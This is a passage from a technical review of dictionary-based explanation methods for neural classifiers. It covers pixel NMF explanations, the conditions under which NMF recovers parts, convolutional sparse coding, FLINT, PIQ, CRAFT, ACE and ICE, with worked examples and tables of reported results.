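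Similar masks exist for signals, including FreqRISE and FLEXtime. According to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), FreqRISE needs many altered samples and gives noisy results, while FLEXtime shows which frequencies matter but not when they matter.

In the watermark experiment, the baselines DFT-LRP, WAM and CartoonX did no better on the stripe and the dotted line than making no correction. The choice of atoms partly explains this. Subtracting a wave that covers the whole image to remove a stripe also damages the digit, whereas a dictionary learned from watermarked images can include an atom for the watermark. But the comparison used simplified versions of the baselines. WAM ran without the averaging or integration that its developers recommend, and CartoonX used 10 noise samples per step instead of the 64 its developers used.

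### Larger inputs

DictXAI requires inputs of a fixed size, so it can't directly handle text or photographs of different dimensions. Schnake and colleagues also warn that the number of atoms needed to keep the same level of detail can grow exponentially with the dimensions of the input. The Gabor dictionary has 25 positions for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Even without exponential growth, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 64 times as many positions at the same spacing, for a total of about 640,000 atoms before adding colour.

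Most of those atoms would be copies of the same few hundred patterns in different places, because an atom made of pixels has a fixed position. The researchers suggest convolutional sparse coding, which stores each pattern once and uses the code to specify where it occurs. This saves memory, but neighbouring copies of a pattern are still nearly identical when the method computes the code, and Sulam and colleagues caution that the conditions for their stability bound may become prohibitively strict for such dictionaries.

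## Pixel dictionaries, and why they fail when objects move within the image

Pixel atoms have fixed positions, which does little harm when images are small and their content is centred. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues worked with such images in *Explaining classification systems using sparse dictionaries* (2019), three years before L2I. They used sparse NMF to learn atoms from the pixels, then used those atoms to explain a classifier's decisions.

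Their method starts with an image x, the class c that the classifier chose for it, and a dictionary D. It looks for the code α, without negative coefficients, that maximizes

log p_c(Dα) − λ₁‖Dα − x‖² + λ₂S(α)

Here p_c(Dα) is the probability the classifier assigns to class c for the rebuilt image. The second term keeps the rebuilt image close to x, and the third rewards sparse codes. The atoms with the largest coefficients form the explanation. The classifier therefore influences which code the method finds, but the method computes no class weights. A large coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution, as the siren in the street recording showed.

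The algorithm follows the gradient of this objective uphill and uses a projection from Hoyer to keep the code non-negative and sparse. The projection finds the nearest code with a chosen sparseness, which for K coefficients is

(√K − (α₁ + … + α_K)/‖α‖) / (√K − 1)

This equals 0 if all coefficients are the same and 1 if only one is above zero. The code (3, 1, 0, 0) scores about 0.74. Apicella and colleagues call their method model-agnostic, meaning it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. But without access to the network, estimating the gradient would take about one extra run of the classifier per atom at every step.

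### Two collections and a few pictures

The classifier was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The researchers trained one copy on the MNIST digits and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of equally small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They labelled 98.86% and 91.43% of the test images correctly, respectively. The researchers chose 200 atoms after finding that the first 100 principal components covered more than 95% of the variance.

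They learned a single dictionary for all ten digit classes, but considered Fashion-MNIST too complex for this and learned a separate dictionary for each of its classes. This limits what an explanation can show, because every atom in the shirt dictionary comes from shirts. If the classifier mistook a bag for a shirt, the explanation could hardly point to the bag's handle.

The evidence consists of a few pictures, all of which the classifier labelled correctly. The selected atoms included curves for a 3, straight lines for a 7 and sleeves for a shirt. With a much less sparse dictionary, no coefficient stood out and it was hard to select atoms. The paper contains no quantitative test, although the researchers planned numerical and human evaluations. A comparison with ordinary sparse coding would have been especially useful, because that method doesn't use the classifier but would also rebuild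 a 7 from straight lines.

### Explaining a better digit than the one in the image

The first term of the objective rises with the classifier's confidence, even when the added confidence comes from parts that aren't in the image. Suppose the classifier gives a badly written 4 a probability of 60%, and some code rebuilds the image exactly. Leaving sparseness aside, the objective is log 0.6, or −0.51. Suppose also that an extra atom would lengthen the crossbar, raising the probability to 95% and adding 0.3 to the squared distance. With λ₁ = 1, the objective rises to −0.05 − 0.3 = −0.35, so the explanation includes a stroke that isn't in the image. With λ₁ = 2, it would fall to −0.65 and the explanation would leave the stroke out, so the stroke's inclusion depends on a setting unrelated to the classifier.

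A very confident classifier causes the opposite problem. If the rebuilt image already has a probability of 99.9%, the first term can rise by only 0.001. Reconstruction and sparseness then determine almost all of the explanation, so two classifiers that are both very confident in the class would get nearly the same one.

In *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2020) used added parts to explain why the classifier did not choose another class. They ran the optimization a second time with the other class as the target. For a 4 that might have been a 9, the second code included a horizontal stroke at the top, which would help close the loop of a 9. The second run is meant to add parts that the image lacks, but the objective has the same form in both runs, so the first run can add them too.

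This version also adjusts λ₁ automatically, raising it by 1% per step while the objective is still changing and lowering it by 1% once the objective settles. The pull towards the actual image therefore weakens just as the code settles. (The paper prints the distance term with a plus sign, which would reward codes far from the image. The minus sign in the 2019 paper is evidently the intended one.)

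The researchers grouped the 200 atoms into 25 clusters and kept one atom from each, so that the coefficients would not be spread over near-identical atoms. Across ten images, the average distance between the atoms in an explanation rose from 2.3 to 2.8. This distance measures how varied the atoms are. The paper reports no other measurement of the explanations, so it does not test whether the classifier relies on those atoms.

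### From pixel atoms to segments

Apicella and colleagues later criticised their own method. In a paper that traced relevance back to atoms before DictXAI did, they wrote that explanations based only on inputs and outputs may miss the actual reasons for a decision. In a test on a network that recognised facial expressions, replacing parts with random noise according to the new method's ranking lowered the class score more than following the old method's ranking.

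They used faces for this test because learning a dictionary from a large collection takes so much computation. For more varied photographs, they replaced the dictionary with segments of the image. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2021) extended this approach in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*. Each atom is one segment with zeros everywhere else, and its coefficient is 1, so the atoms add up exactly to the image. The segments can also be nested, with large regions divided into smaller ones. When a classifier labelled a cat as a bow tie, the segments suggested it did so because the cat's head was at the neck of a shirt.

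Segments avoid the problem of position because each image gets its own atoms, but the images then no longer share a dictionary. The group had criticised LIME for this in 2020, since explanations built from different segments are hard to compare. In the 2021 paper, the group also tried a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it. For photographs of faces, changing the two most relevant of ten numbers seemed to alter features such as hair length and style. These numbers have the same role in every image, but the rebuilt face is no longer a weighted sum of patterns that can be viewed separately.

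### Why a sound can move and an object cannot

L2I avoids the problem along the time axis because each spectrogram frame is a separate sample, so a bark uses the same atoms whenever it occurs.

A pixel dictionary treats the whole image as one sample. A 28-by-28 image becomes a list of 784 numbers, and its code has one coefficient per atom. Each coefficient can give the amount of a pattern but not its position, so the position has to be part of the atom.

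A single pattern of 5 by 5 pixels on a black background can have its top left corner in any of the first 24 rows and 24 columns, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible images. Let X be the matrix whose columns are these images.

These columns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Equivalently, any weighted sum of the images with at least one non-zero weight is non-zero at some pixel. To see why, take the image with a non-zero weight whose pattern comes first in reading order, row by row from the top left. Its first lit pixel is dark in every other image with a non-zero weight, because their first lit pixels come later. The sum is therefore non-zero at that pixel.

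So X has rank 576, meaning that it has 576 linearly independent columns. A product DA with K atoms has rank at most K, so an exact factorization needs at least 576 atoms to represent one pattern.

This argument doesn't depend on signs, so it applies to PCA and sparse coding as well as NMF. Two patterns would have 1,152 shifted copies, more than the image's 784 pixels. A dictionary of single pixels would then be smaller and still rebuild every image exactly, but it would explain nothing. With too few atoms, the factorization can only approximate the images, for example with blurred patches that each cover several neighbouring positions. Similarly, Hoyer found that NMF learned round blobs from filtered patches of natural images. A strong sparseness constraint on the codes produced edges at various angles instead, but each edge still had a fixed position within its patch.

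Audio has the same problem along the frequency axis. If a voice rises from 200 to 220 hertz, its overtone at 2,000 hertz moves to 2,200. The frequency bins in L2I are about 43 hertz apart, so this overtone moves by almost five bins and the old atom no longer fits. A dictionary for singing therefore needs atoms for many pitches.

### When NMF recovers parts

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, proved that NMF recovers the correct parts under three conditions:

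- every image is a sum of parts, each in one of a fixed number of positions,
- each part in each position has a pixel that no other part or position lights up,
- the collection contains every combination of positions.

The solution is then unique, apart from the order and scale of the atoms.

They tested this on artificial images of a swimmer with a torso and four limbs. Each limb could be in any of four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 images. NMF recovered 16 atoms, one for each limb in each position. By the theorem this is the correct answer, but a person would say that the swimmer has four limbs. Nothing in the dictionary indicates that four of the atoms show the same arm in different positions.

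Faint copies of the torso also appeared in several limb atoms. The torso violates the conditions because it is in every image. NMF could, for example, add the torso to all four atoms for the left arm, and it would still appear exactly once in each image because every image uses exactly one of those atoms.

Objects that move freely violate the second condition too. If the 5-by-5 pattern is a solid square, neighbouring copies overlap so much that only the four copies in the corners of the image contain a pixel that no other copy covers. Uniqueness also requires dark pixels. Donoho and Stodden showed that if every pixel in every image is above some positive value, many different dictionaries fit equally well. A photograph taken in daylight may have no dark pixels, unlike an image of a digit on a black background.

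The results on faces fit this account. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2016) confirms Hoyer's finding for the poorly aligned ORL photographs and reports that most NMF atoms resembled whole faces. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) reports that the images NMF learned were stable against noise and different starting points. This stability helps anyone who wants to reproduce an explanation, but an atom that shows a whole face can also be stable.

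### Aligning the images or cutting them up

Ordinary NMF can work if the images are aligned first. The MNIST digits come centred and scaled to a similar size, which helped both Apicella and colleagues and DictXAI. An atom can then represent a part in its usual place, such as the loop at the top of a 9, so the dictionary preserves the arrangement of parts. Alignment discards each object's original location and size unless the procedure stores them.

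*Transform Invariant Auto-encoder* (2017) presents a network that learns to align images by describing the shape of a digit separately from its shift. Shifted copies of a digit received similar descriptions. But alignment works only if each image has one main object, because a single shift can't line up several objects at once, such as three cars and a dog in a street scene.

*Permutation NMF* (Barbarino, 2016) instead gives each atom its own shift. Each coefficient contains an amount and a shift, so one atom can represent a pattern anywhere in the image. From ten noisy 20-by-20 images, the algorithm recovered a square and a cross that moved around the frame. Each atom can appear only once per image, so repeated objects require a second factorization. Barbarino tested the method only on artificial images and had no proof that it converges.

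Another option is to cut the images into small patches and treat each patch as a sample, like a frame of a spectrogram. The patch's place in the image gives the pattern's rough location, but the pattern can still move within the patch. A 5-by-5 pattern has 16 positions where it fits inside an 8-by-8 patch, and another 128 where the patch's edge cuts off part of it. Bristow and Lucey (2014) point out in *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* that cutting a signal at arbitrary places increases the number of atoms needed to rebuild it. *Convolutional Dictionary Learning* (2017) notes that atoms learned from patches are often shifted versions of one another.

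Patches also limit how large a part can be. The factorization has no information about which patches were neighbours, so a face with the eyes below the mouth could produce almost the same samples as a normal one.

### Convolutional sparse coding

Convolutional sparse coding, which DictXAI's developers suggested for larger inputs, solves

minimize ½‖x − (d₁∗z₁ + … + d_K∗z_K)‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z₁, …, z_K)

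Each atom d_k is a small pattern of length at most 1, and z_k is a map with one coefficient for each position. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which places a copy of the atom at every position, multiplies it by the coefficient there, and adds the copies. One atom of 25 numbers can replace the 576 atoms of the earlier example, and the single non-zero entry in its map gives the location. As *Dictionary Learning under Symmetries via Group Representations* (2023) explains, this is dictionary learning in which all shifted copies of an atom also count as atoms.

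As in L2I, the sparsity penalty rules out a trivial dictionary. Barbarino notes that a single-pixel atom can rebuild any image if the code may place it at every position. To rebuild a solid square of 25 pixels with value 1, that atom needs 25 coefficients of 1, which add up to 25. A square atom with Euclidean norm 1 has 25 pixels with value 0.2, so it needs only one coefficient of 5, and the penalty is a fifth as large.

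Mairal and colleagues learned 100 convolutional atoms from 30 natural images. The atoms were generally well centred, and some were more complex than atoms learned from separate patches. As with other dictionary methods, the atoms can differ slightly between runs, but Bristow and Lucey report that repeated runs reached similar quality.

The maps preserve the location and arrangement of parts, but adding up a map to get one score per atom discards them. Changes in size and angle remain a problem, because a pattern that is twice as large or turned on its side needs another atom. *Fast Rotational Sparse Coding* (2018) presents a method that handles rotation, but an object can also change in ways that no simple transformation describes. For example, a dog's ear seen from the front has different pixels from the same ear seen from the side.

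### Positions and crops in a hidden layer

The hidden layers of a trained classifier can help with such changes, because the network may have learned to respond similarly to both views of the ear. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so when an object moves, its activations move across the feature map roughly unchanged. A feature map with 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels can therefore supply 49 samples of 2,048 numbers each. Factorizing these samples gives each atom a 7-by-7 map, which has the same role as a row of H in L2I.

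The location is coarse. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, and each usually responds to a much larger area. Scale is uncertain too. A late layer may respond similarly to a large and a small ear, but this depends on the training and has to be checked for each network.

Researchers can also pass crops of the photograph through the network and use one list of activations per crop, as in the CRAFT method. The crop's borders show where the part was, and the crop's size limits how large a part can be. Enlarging the crops to the network's usual input size also enlarges their contents, so the network may respond differently to an ear in a crop than to the same ear in the full photograph.

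Smaller samples may also make the factorization less ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, links the uniqueness of NMF to sufficiently pure examples. A crop of an ear is more likely to be pure than a photograph of a whole dog. A position in a late layer is less certain to be pure, because its activations can reflect much of the surrounding image.

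Whether the samples are positions or crops, the factorization treats them as an unordered collection. Atoms for ears and muzzles could be strongly active in both a photograph of a dog and a scrambled version of it. If the classifier relies on the ears being above the muzzle, separate scores for the two atoms won't show this.

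## Trained interpreters for images: FLINT and Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization

Hidden layers can respond to an ear wherever it appears in an image, but an atom built from their activations has no picture to show what it represents. L2I avoided this problem because each of its coefficients belonged to a spectrum that a person could play as sound. FLINT and Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization (PIQ) also train an interpreter on a classifier's hidden layers, but they work on images, and each needs its own way to show what the atoms mean. FLINT, which was compared with L2I earlier, generates pictures for each atom after training. PIQ trains a decoder that produces one explanation for the whole image.

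### FLINT's attributes

Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, train a classifier f and an interpreter g together. A small network Ψ, about three layers deep, receives the activations of one or two late layers of f. It outputs J non-negative numbers, φ₁(x), …, φ_J(x), which the researchers call attributes. A linear layer then predicts the class:

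g(x) = softmax(WᵀΦ(x)), where Φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ_J(x))

FLINT scores an attribute's relevance to one decision with the formula that L2I later used. It also averages these scores over all training images assigned to a class to show which attributes generally matter for that class.

FLINT's dictionary is its set of attribute functions. A nonlinear decoder network rebuilds the image from the J numbers these functions output, so the rebuilt image is not a sum of dictionary patterns, and the effect of one attribute on it can depend on the others.

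Parekh and colleagues describe FLINT as interpretable by design, although the prediction comes from f, which does not use the attributes. They acknowledge that complete faithfulness is therefore not guaranteed, and suggest using g as the final classifier where faithfulness is essential.

### Four aims in one loss

The training minimizes the classifier's ordinary prediction loss plus three further terms. The first makes the interpreter agree with the classifier:

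L_of = −(g₁ log f₁ + g₂ log f₂ + …)

L2I's fidelity loss swaps f and g relative to FLINT's. FLINT's version favours an interpreter that gives the classifier's top class a probability of 1 over one that reproduces the classifier's probabilities. For example, if f gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, FLINT's loss is 0.67 when g matches them exactly, but only 0.51 when g gives the first class a probability of 1.

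The second term is the squared error between the image and the decoder's reconstruction. When the researchers left it out, most attributes no longer responded to a recognisable pattern.

The third term is meant to make explanations short without leaving most attributes unused. FLINT converts the attribute values into proportions with softmax and computes their entropy, which is low when one value dominates and high when all are similar. Training lowers the entropy for each image and raises the entropy of the average attribute values over a batch. For example, two images with attribute values (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have an entropy of about 0.09. Their average, (2, 2), has the maximum entropy of 0.69. If both images had the values (4, 0), the average would also have an entropy of 0.09, and the second attribute would be unused. A penalty on the total size of the values keeps them from growing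 without limit.

### Making a picture of an attribute

To show what an attribute responds to, FLINT first finds the three training images of a class that activate it most. These may all be white dogs, which doesn't reveal whether the attribute responds to the fur, the face or the background. FLINT therefore takes a faint copy of each image, at 30 or 40% of its intensity, and adjusts the pixels over 300 steps to maximize

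λ_φ φ_j(x) − λ_tv TV(x) − λ_bo Bo(x)

TV penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and Bo penalizes values outside the permitted range. The procedure strengthens whatever activates the attribute. For the white dogs, the strongest changes appeared around the eyes and nose. Another attribute responded to long sleeves on pullovers, coats and shirts, and a third responded mainly to wheels on cars and trucks.

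These pictures show what would activate the attribute more strongly, which may not be what activated it in the original photograph. Like the pixel method of Apicella and colleagues, the optimization can add parts that weren't there.

### Results on small images

The researchers used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and ten classes of hand-drawn sketches from QuickDraw. The dictionaries had 24 to 36 attributes.

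| Images | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, FLINT's classifier | Accuracy, FLINT's interpreter | Fidelity, FLINT | Fidelity, VIBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 93.2% | 65.5% |
| QuickDraw | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 78.6% |

Training the classifier and interpreter together did not make the classifier less accurate, and on three of the four collections the interpreter was almost as accurate as the classifier. As with L2I, the comparison with VIBI favours FLINT, which can use the classifier's hidden layers. FLINT can also be applied post-hoc, with the classifier held fixed. In that setting, fidelity stayed about the same or rose slightly on three collections but fell to 89.1% on CIFAR-10, so joint training may have made that classifier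 easier to imitate. With 180 attributes for 200 bird species, the jointly trained interpreter agreed with the classifier on 80.0% of photographs.

High fidelity can also mean that the attributes merely repeat the class labels. On QuickDraw, fidelity rose from 78.0% with the ninth convolutional layer to 85.6% with the thirteenth and 96.0% with the sixteenth. But when Parekh and colleagues used the network's last block, only one attribute was active per image and each attribute belonged to a single class, so the interpreter would explain "dog" by the presence of a "dog" attribute. They therefore chose somewhat earlier layers.

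In a survey, 20 people compared pictures of ten attributes with written descriptions, four of which were deliberately wrong. They agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected the wrong ones 83.7%. Most respondents had advanced training in computing or a related field, and the researchers wrote the descriptions. The survey shows that people can match a description to the pictures, which is easier than coming up with one or predicting what the classifier will do.

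### Larger photographs

FLINT's pictures are harder to read when the photographs are larger. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) replaces both the decoder and the pixel optimization with a pretrained image generator. Its method, VisCoIN, translates the attribute values into the generator's input. A user can multiply one value by up to four and see how the generated image changes. Increasing one attribute enlarged a bird's red eye. Increasing another gave a face both a squint and a beard, so a clear picture can still mix two features.

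The researchers also tested faithfulness by decoding an image before and after setting the relevant attributes to zero, and measuring how much the interpreter's probability for the class fell. With a relevance threshold of 0.1, the median fall on bird photographs was 0.251 for VisCoIN and 0.004 for FLINT. On portraits sorted into young and old, the medians were close, at 0.267 for VisCoIN and 0.254 for FLINT.

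The bird result reflects FLINT's decoder more than its attributes. The interpreter identified 77.2% of the species from real photographs but only 4.5% from FLINT's reconstructions. The probability of the right class was probably near zero before anything was removed, so it could hardly fall. VisCoIN has a training term that makes the original classifier recognise the generated images. Without this term, VisCoIN's score on the birds dropped from 0.146 to 0.001 at a threshold of 0.2.

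### PIQ's codebook

*Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (PIQ; Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2023) keeps the grid of the feature map instead of reducing it to one number per attribute. A small adapter network transforms the feature map, and PIQ then replaces the list of activations in each cell with the most similar vector from a dictionary, or codebook. This operation, vector quantization, comes from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), who call it one of the simplest dictionary learning algorithms in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. In the dictionary equation, each cell's code has one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

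PIQ divides the codebook equally among the classes and uses only the section for the class c that the classifier predicted. The atom for the cell in row i and column j is number

k_ij = argmin_k ‖h′_ij − d_k^c‖

where h′_ij is the cell's list of adapted activations and d_k^c is atom k in the section for class c. For MNIST, the feature map has 4 by 4 cells with 128 numbers each, and the codebook has 256 atoms, or about 25 per digit.

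Suppose a feature map has 2 by 2 cells with two numbers in each, and the classifier predicts "dog". The dog section contains atom 1 = (1, 0), atom 2 = (0, 1) and atom 3 = (0, 0).

| Cell | Adapted activations | Nearest atom | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.14 |
| Top right | (0.8, 0.3) | 1 | 0.36 |
| Bottom left | (0.1, 0.2) | 3 | 0.22 |
| Bottom right | (0.2, 0.9) | 2 | 0.22 |

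The code is the grid with 1, 1 in the top row and 3, 2 in the bottom row. The decoder receives the four chosen vectors in this arrangement and generates the explanation from them. Swapping the two columns would change the bottom row to 2, 3 but use the same atoms, so the codebook, unlike a pixel dictionary, doesn't need a separate copy of each atom for every position.

PIQ must assign each cell an atom from the predicted class, even if the match is poor. If the classifier had predicted "cat", PIQ would have described the same activations with cat atoms.

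### What the decoder learns to draw

The training loss has three terms:

d(drawing, target) + ‖h′ − sg(q)‖² + ‖sg(h′) − q‖²

Here q is the grid of chosen atoms, and sg marks a quantity that the training step treats as constant. The second term therefore moves the adapted activations towards the atoms, and the third moves the atoms towards the activations. Choosing the nearest atom gives no usable gradient, because a small change in h′ usually doesn't change the choice. Van den Oord and colleagues solve this by copying the gradient at the decoder's input directly to h′.

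The first term compares the drawing with a target mask, which Paissan and colleagues prepare without using the classifier. For digits and sketches, the target is the image itself. For sound, it contains every spectrogram cell above 35% of the maximum. For ImageNet photographs, one existing model places a box around the named object, and another, Segment Anything, outlines the object inside it. Specific labels gave poor outlines, so the researchers used broader ones, such as "bird" for an indigo bunting.

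This loss does not reward the interpreter for finding the evidence the classifier used. Suppose a classifier recognises canoes by the water around them. The target still outlines the boat, so an interpreter that matches its target perfectly will not show that the classifier relied on the water. Likewise, if a classifier identifies a 7 by its top bar, the target is still the whole 7. Paissan and colleagues maintain that PIQ is not solving a segmentation task, since it starts from the classifier's representations. But those representations can contain enough information to outline an object even if the last layer uses little of it.

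Mistakes in the target masks also carry over into PIQ's explanations. Some masks for "bathing cap" included parts of the body, and some for "paddle" contained no paddle. The researchers suggest this as one reason people found PIQ's explanations hardest to recognise for these two classes.

Another risk is that the decoder draws a typical member of the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that explainers trained together with a model that predicts from their explanations can encode the prediction in the explanation. PIQ is trained differently, but its decoder receives the class directly, through the choice of codebook section. For MNIST and QuickDraw, PIQ multiplies the decoder's output by the input, so the explanation can't contain strokes missing from the image. For Fashion-MNIST, it uses the decoder's output as it is, so a sleeve could appear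 where there was none. One check would be to deliberately select the wrong section and see whether the decoder still produces a convincing example of that section's class, but the PIQ paper doesn't report such a check.

The ImageNet version also weakens the role of the codebook. In the published pseudocode, the last decoding step receives both the chosen atoms and the adapted activations from before quantization, so some of the information in the drawing can bypass the atoms.

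### Tests on digits, clothes and sketches

Paissan and colleagues measured faithfulness and input fidelity, a score they introduced with PIQ and later used for L-MAC.

| Method | MNIST, input fidelity | MNIST, faithfulness | Fashion-MNIST, input fidelity | Fashion-MNIST, faithfulness | QuickDraw, input fidelity | QuickDraw, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQ | 98.0% | 0.588 | 81.3% | 0.773 | 60.9% | 0.675 |
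| L2I, adapted to images | 96.6% | 0.453 | 68.3% | 0.343 | 26.0% | 0.340 |
| VIBI | 73.9% | 0.369 | 42.4% | 0.578 | 26.4% | 0.341 |
| Grad-CAM | 23.9% | 0.046 | 22.9% | 0.058 | 11.3% | 0.168 |
| FLINT | 10.9% | 0.361 | 15.4% | −0.097 | 15.6% | −0.057 |

PIQ has the best results throughout the table, but these are clean images of single objects. An explainer that returned every image unchanged would have an input fidelity of 100%, and subtracting its explanation would leave a blank picture. PIQ's targets for the digits and sketches are unchanged copies of the images. The table therefore mostly measures how well each method copies the image, and gives little evidence of which parts the classifier needed.

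The competitors also had disadvantages. The image version of L2I used 100 NMF atoms, each the size of the whole image. Their positions were fixed, which makes pixel atoms unsuitable for moving objects. FLINT's low input fidelity doesn't contradict its high agreement with the classifier in the earlier table, because that score compared FLINT's predictions with the classifier's. FLINT's pictures were designed to exaggerate one attribute, not to be classified as images.

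Overlapping images are a better test because the explainer has to choose between two objects. Groups of 16 to 23 people rated explanations of these mixtures from 1 to 5. On overlapping digits, PIQ averaged 4.04 and 3.95 in two batches, and no other method exceeded 2.4. On overlapping clothes, it averaged 4.87, against 3.18 for L2I. On sketches mixed in equal parts, PIQ averaged only 2.6, close to the 2.35 for LIME, whose explanations mostly reproduced the input. The ratings show that PIQ often isolates an object matching the predicted class, even though its training included no mixtures, but participants could not see whether the classifier had used all of that object.

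A small experiment also tested PIQ on objects whose positions vary. The researchers placed one or two digits anywhere on a 280-by-280-pixel canvas and trained PIQ to explain each predicted digit separately. This version added a loss that does run the classifier, to keep the explanations of different digits apart. In the published examples, the masks followed the digits, but the paper gives no scores.

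### Tests on photographs and sound

Paissan and colleagues tested PIQ on ten ImageNet classes, using a classifier with 88.2% accuracy. Twenty-three people rated PIQ's explanations 3.63 on average, compared with 2.53 for Grad-CAM. When asked to name the class from the explanation, they were right 86.1% of the time with PIQ and 88.0% with Grad-CAM. PIQ removed more of the background, which left fewer clues. The paper reports no faithfulness scores for photographs, where the difference between the object and the evidence the classifier uses matters most.

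Twenty-two people preferred PIQ to L2I on eight sound mixtures, four from the L2I website and four new. Again, such ratings don't show what the classifier relied on.

Later measurements were much less favourable. Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2024), in *Focal Modulation Networks for Interpretable Sound Classification*, applied PIQ to two classifiers trained on ESC-50. Its input fidelity was 27.8% on the first and 11.0% on the second, and removing the explanation lowered the probability by only about 0.01. On the first classifier, keeping only the strongest tenth of the network's internal map gave an input fidelity of 30.5%. Two of these researchers had developed PIQ, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain its low scores. In L-MAC, Paissan and colleagues, who had also developed PIQ, then replaced the prepared targets with a loss based on the classifier's response to the masked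 sound.

### Atoms, sums and location

| | FLINT | PIQ |
|---|---|---|
| An atom is | A learned function of the hidden activations | A vector in the codebook section of one class |
| Is the decision a weighted sum of atoms? | Yes for the interpreter, no for the original classifier | No, the atoms have no class weights |
| Location is | Not stored separately | In the grid of chosen atoms |

FLINT's attributes can belong to several classes, so a user can see that the interpreter uses wheels as evidence for both cars and trucks. In PIQ, each class would need its own wheel atoms. If the classifier mistook a car for a truck, the explanation would consist of truck atoms, and the user could not see what the two classes had in common.

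"Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization" presents PIQ's lack of relevance scores as an advantage, because inaccurate scores then can't mislead anyone. But without scores, a user can't tell whether one atom contributed more than another. The published explanations also don't show what any individual atom stands for. In practice, the user gets a mask, much as with L-MAC.

FLINT has the opposite weakness, because each attribute is a single number and the attribute values must also encode any information about position that the decoder needs. On QuickDraw, one attribute seemed to control a cat's left ear and another its right ear. A third, which mainly detected blotchy textures, also carried information about heads on the right of the picture. Attributes can therefore mix position with meaning, which makes them harder to name.

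Later codebook methods restore the link between the codebook and the decision. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) keeps a separate codebook for each class but trains a second classifier on the quantized features to match the original one. *ProtoQuant* (2026) leaves the trained feature layers unchanged and replaces the classifier's final layers with a module that uses the codebook, so the new prediction depends on the atoms.

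## CRAFT: factorizing a network's hidden activations to explain photographs

FLINT and PIQ require training a second network to explain a classifier. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by applying NMF directly to a trained classifier's activations. Researchers can remove an atom, feed the rebuilt activations into the classifier's remaining layers, and see how its output changes. CRAFT learns a separate dictionary for each class and illustrates each atom, which its developers call a concept, with the pieces of photographs where it is strongest. Much of the design comes from two earlier methods, ACE and ICE.

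### ACE: clustering pieces of photographs

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues presented ACE, which uses clustering to find recurring patterns in photographs of a class. They took 50 photographs of the class and segmented each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. They resized every segment to the network's input size, padded it with grey, and recorded its activations in a late layer of Inception-V3, a convolutional network. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the segments into 25 clusters, assigning each segment to the nearest cluster centre. They kept the 40 segments closest to each centre and dropped clusters that were small or came from only a few photographs.

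ACE ranks the clusters by TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images whose logit would rise if their activations moved slightly in the cluster's direction.

The clusters were easy to recognise. Thirty people looked for the odd one out among six images, and they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with hand-labelled ones. In a test on 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, removing the five top-ranked clusters made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had labelled correctly. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked from that class.

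Fel and colleagues point out several weaknesses. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, the grey padding may itself affect the activations, and discarding outliers loses an unknown amount of information.

### ICE: every position as a sample

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clustering with a factorization that can rebuild the activations. Their method, ICE, takes the feature maps of n photographs, each with h × w positions and c channels, and rearranges them into a table with n × h × w rows and c columns. Each row is one position in one photograph. NMF then approximates this table, A, by a product:

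A ≈ UWᵀ

The columns of W are the atoms, and each row of U is the code for one position. This factorization is the earlier dictionary equation with rows and columns swapped.

Suppose a photograph's feature map has 2 × 2 positions and three channels, and NMF produces an "ear" atom (1, 1, 0) and a "grass" atom (0, 0, 1).

| Position | Activations | Ear coefficient | Grass coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
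| Top left | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |

Putting the ear coefficients back on the grid gives a map with 2 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row.

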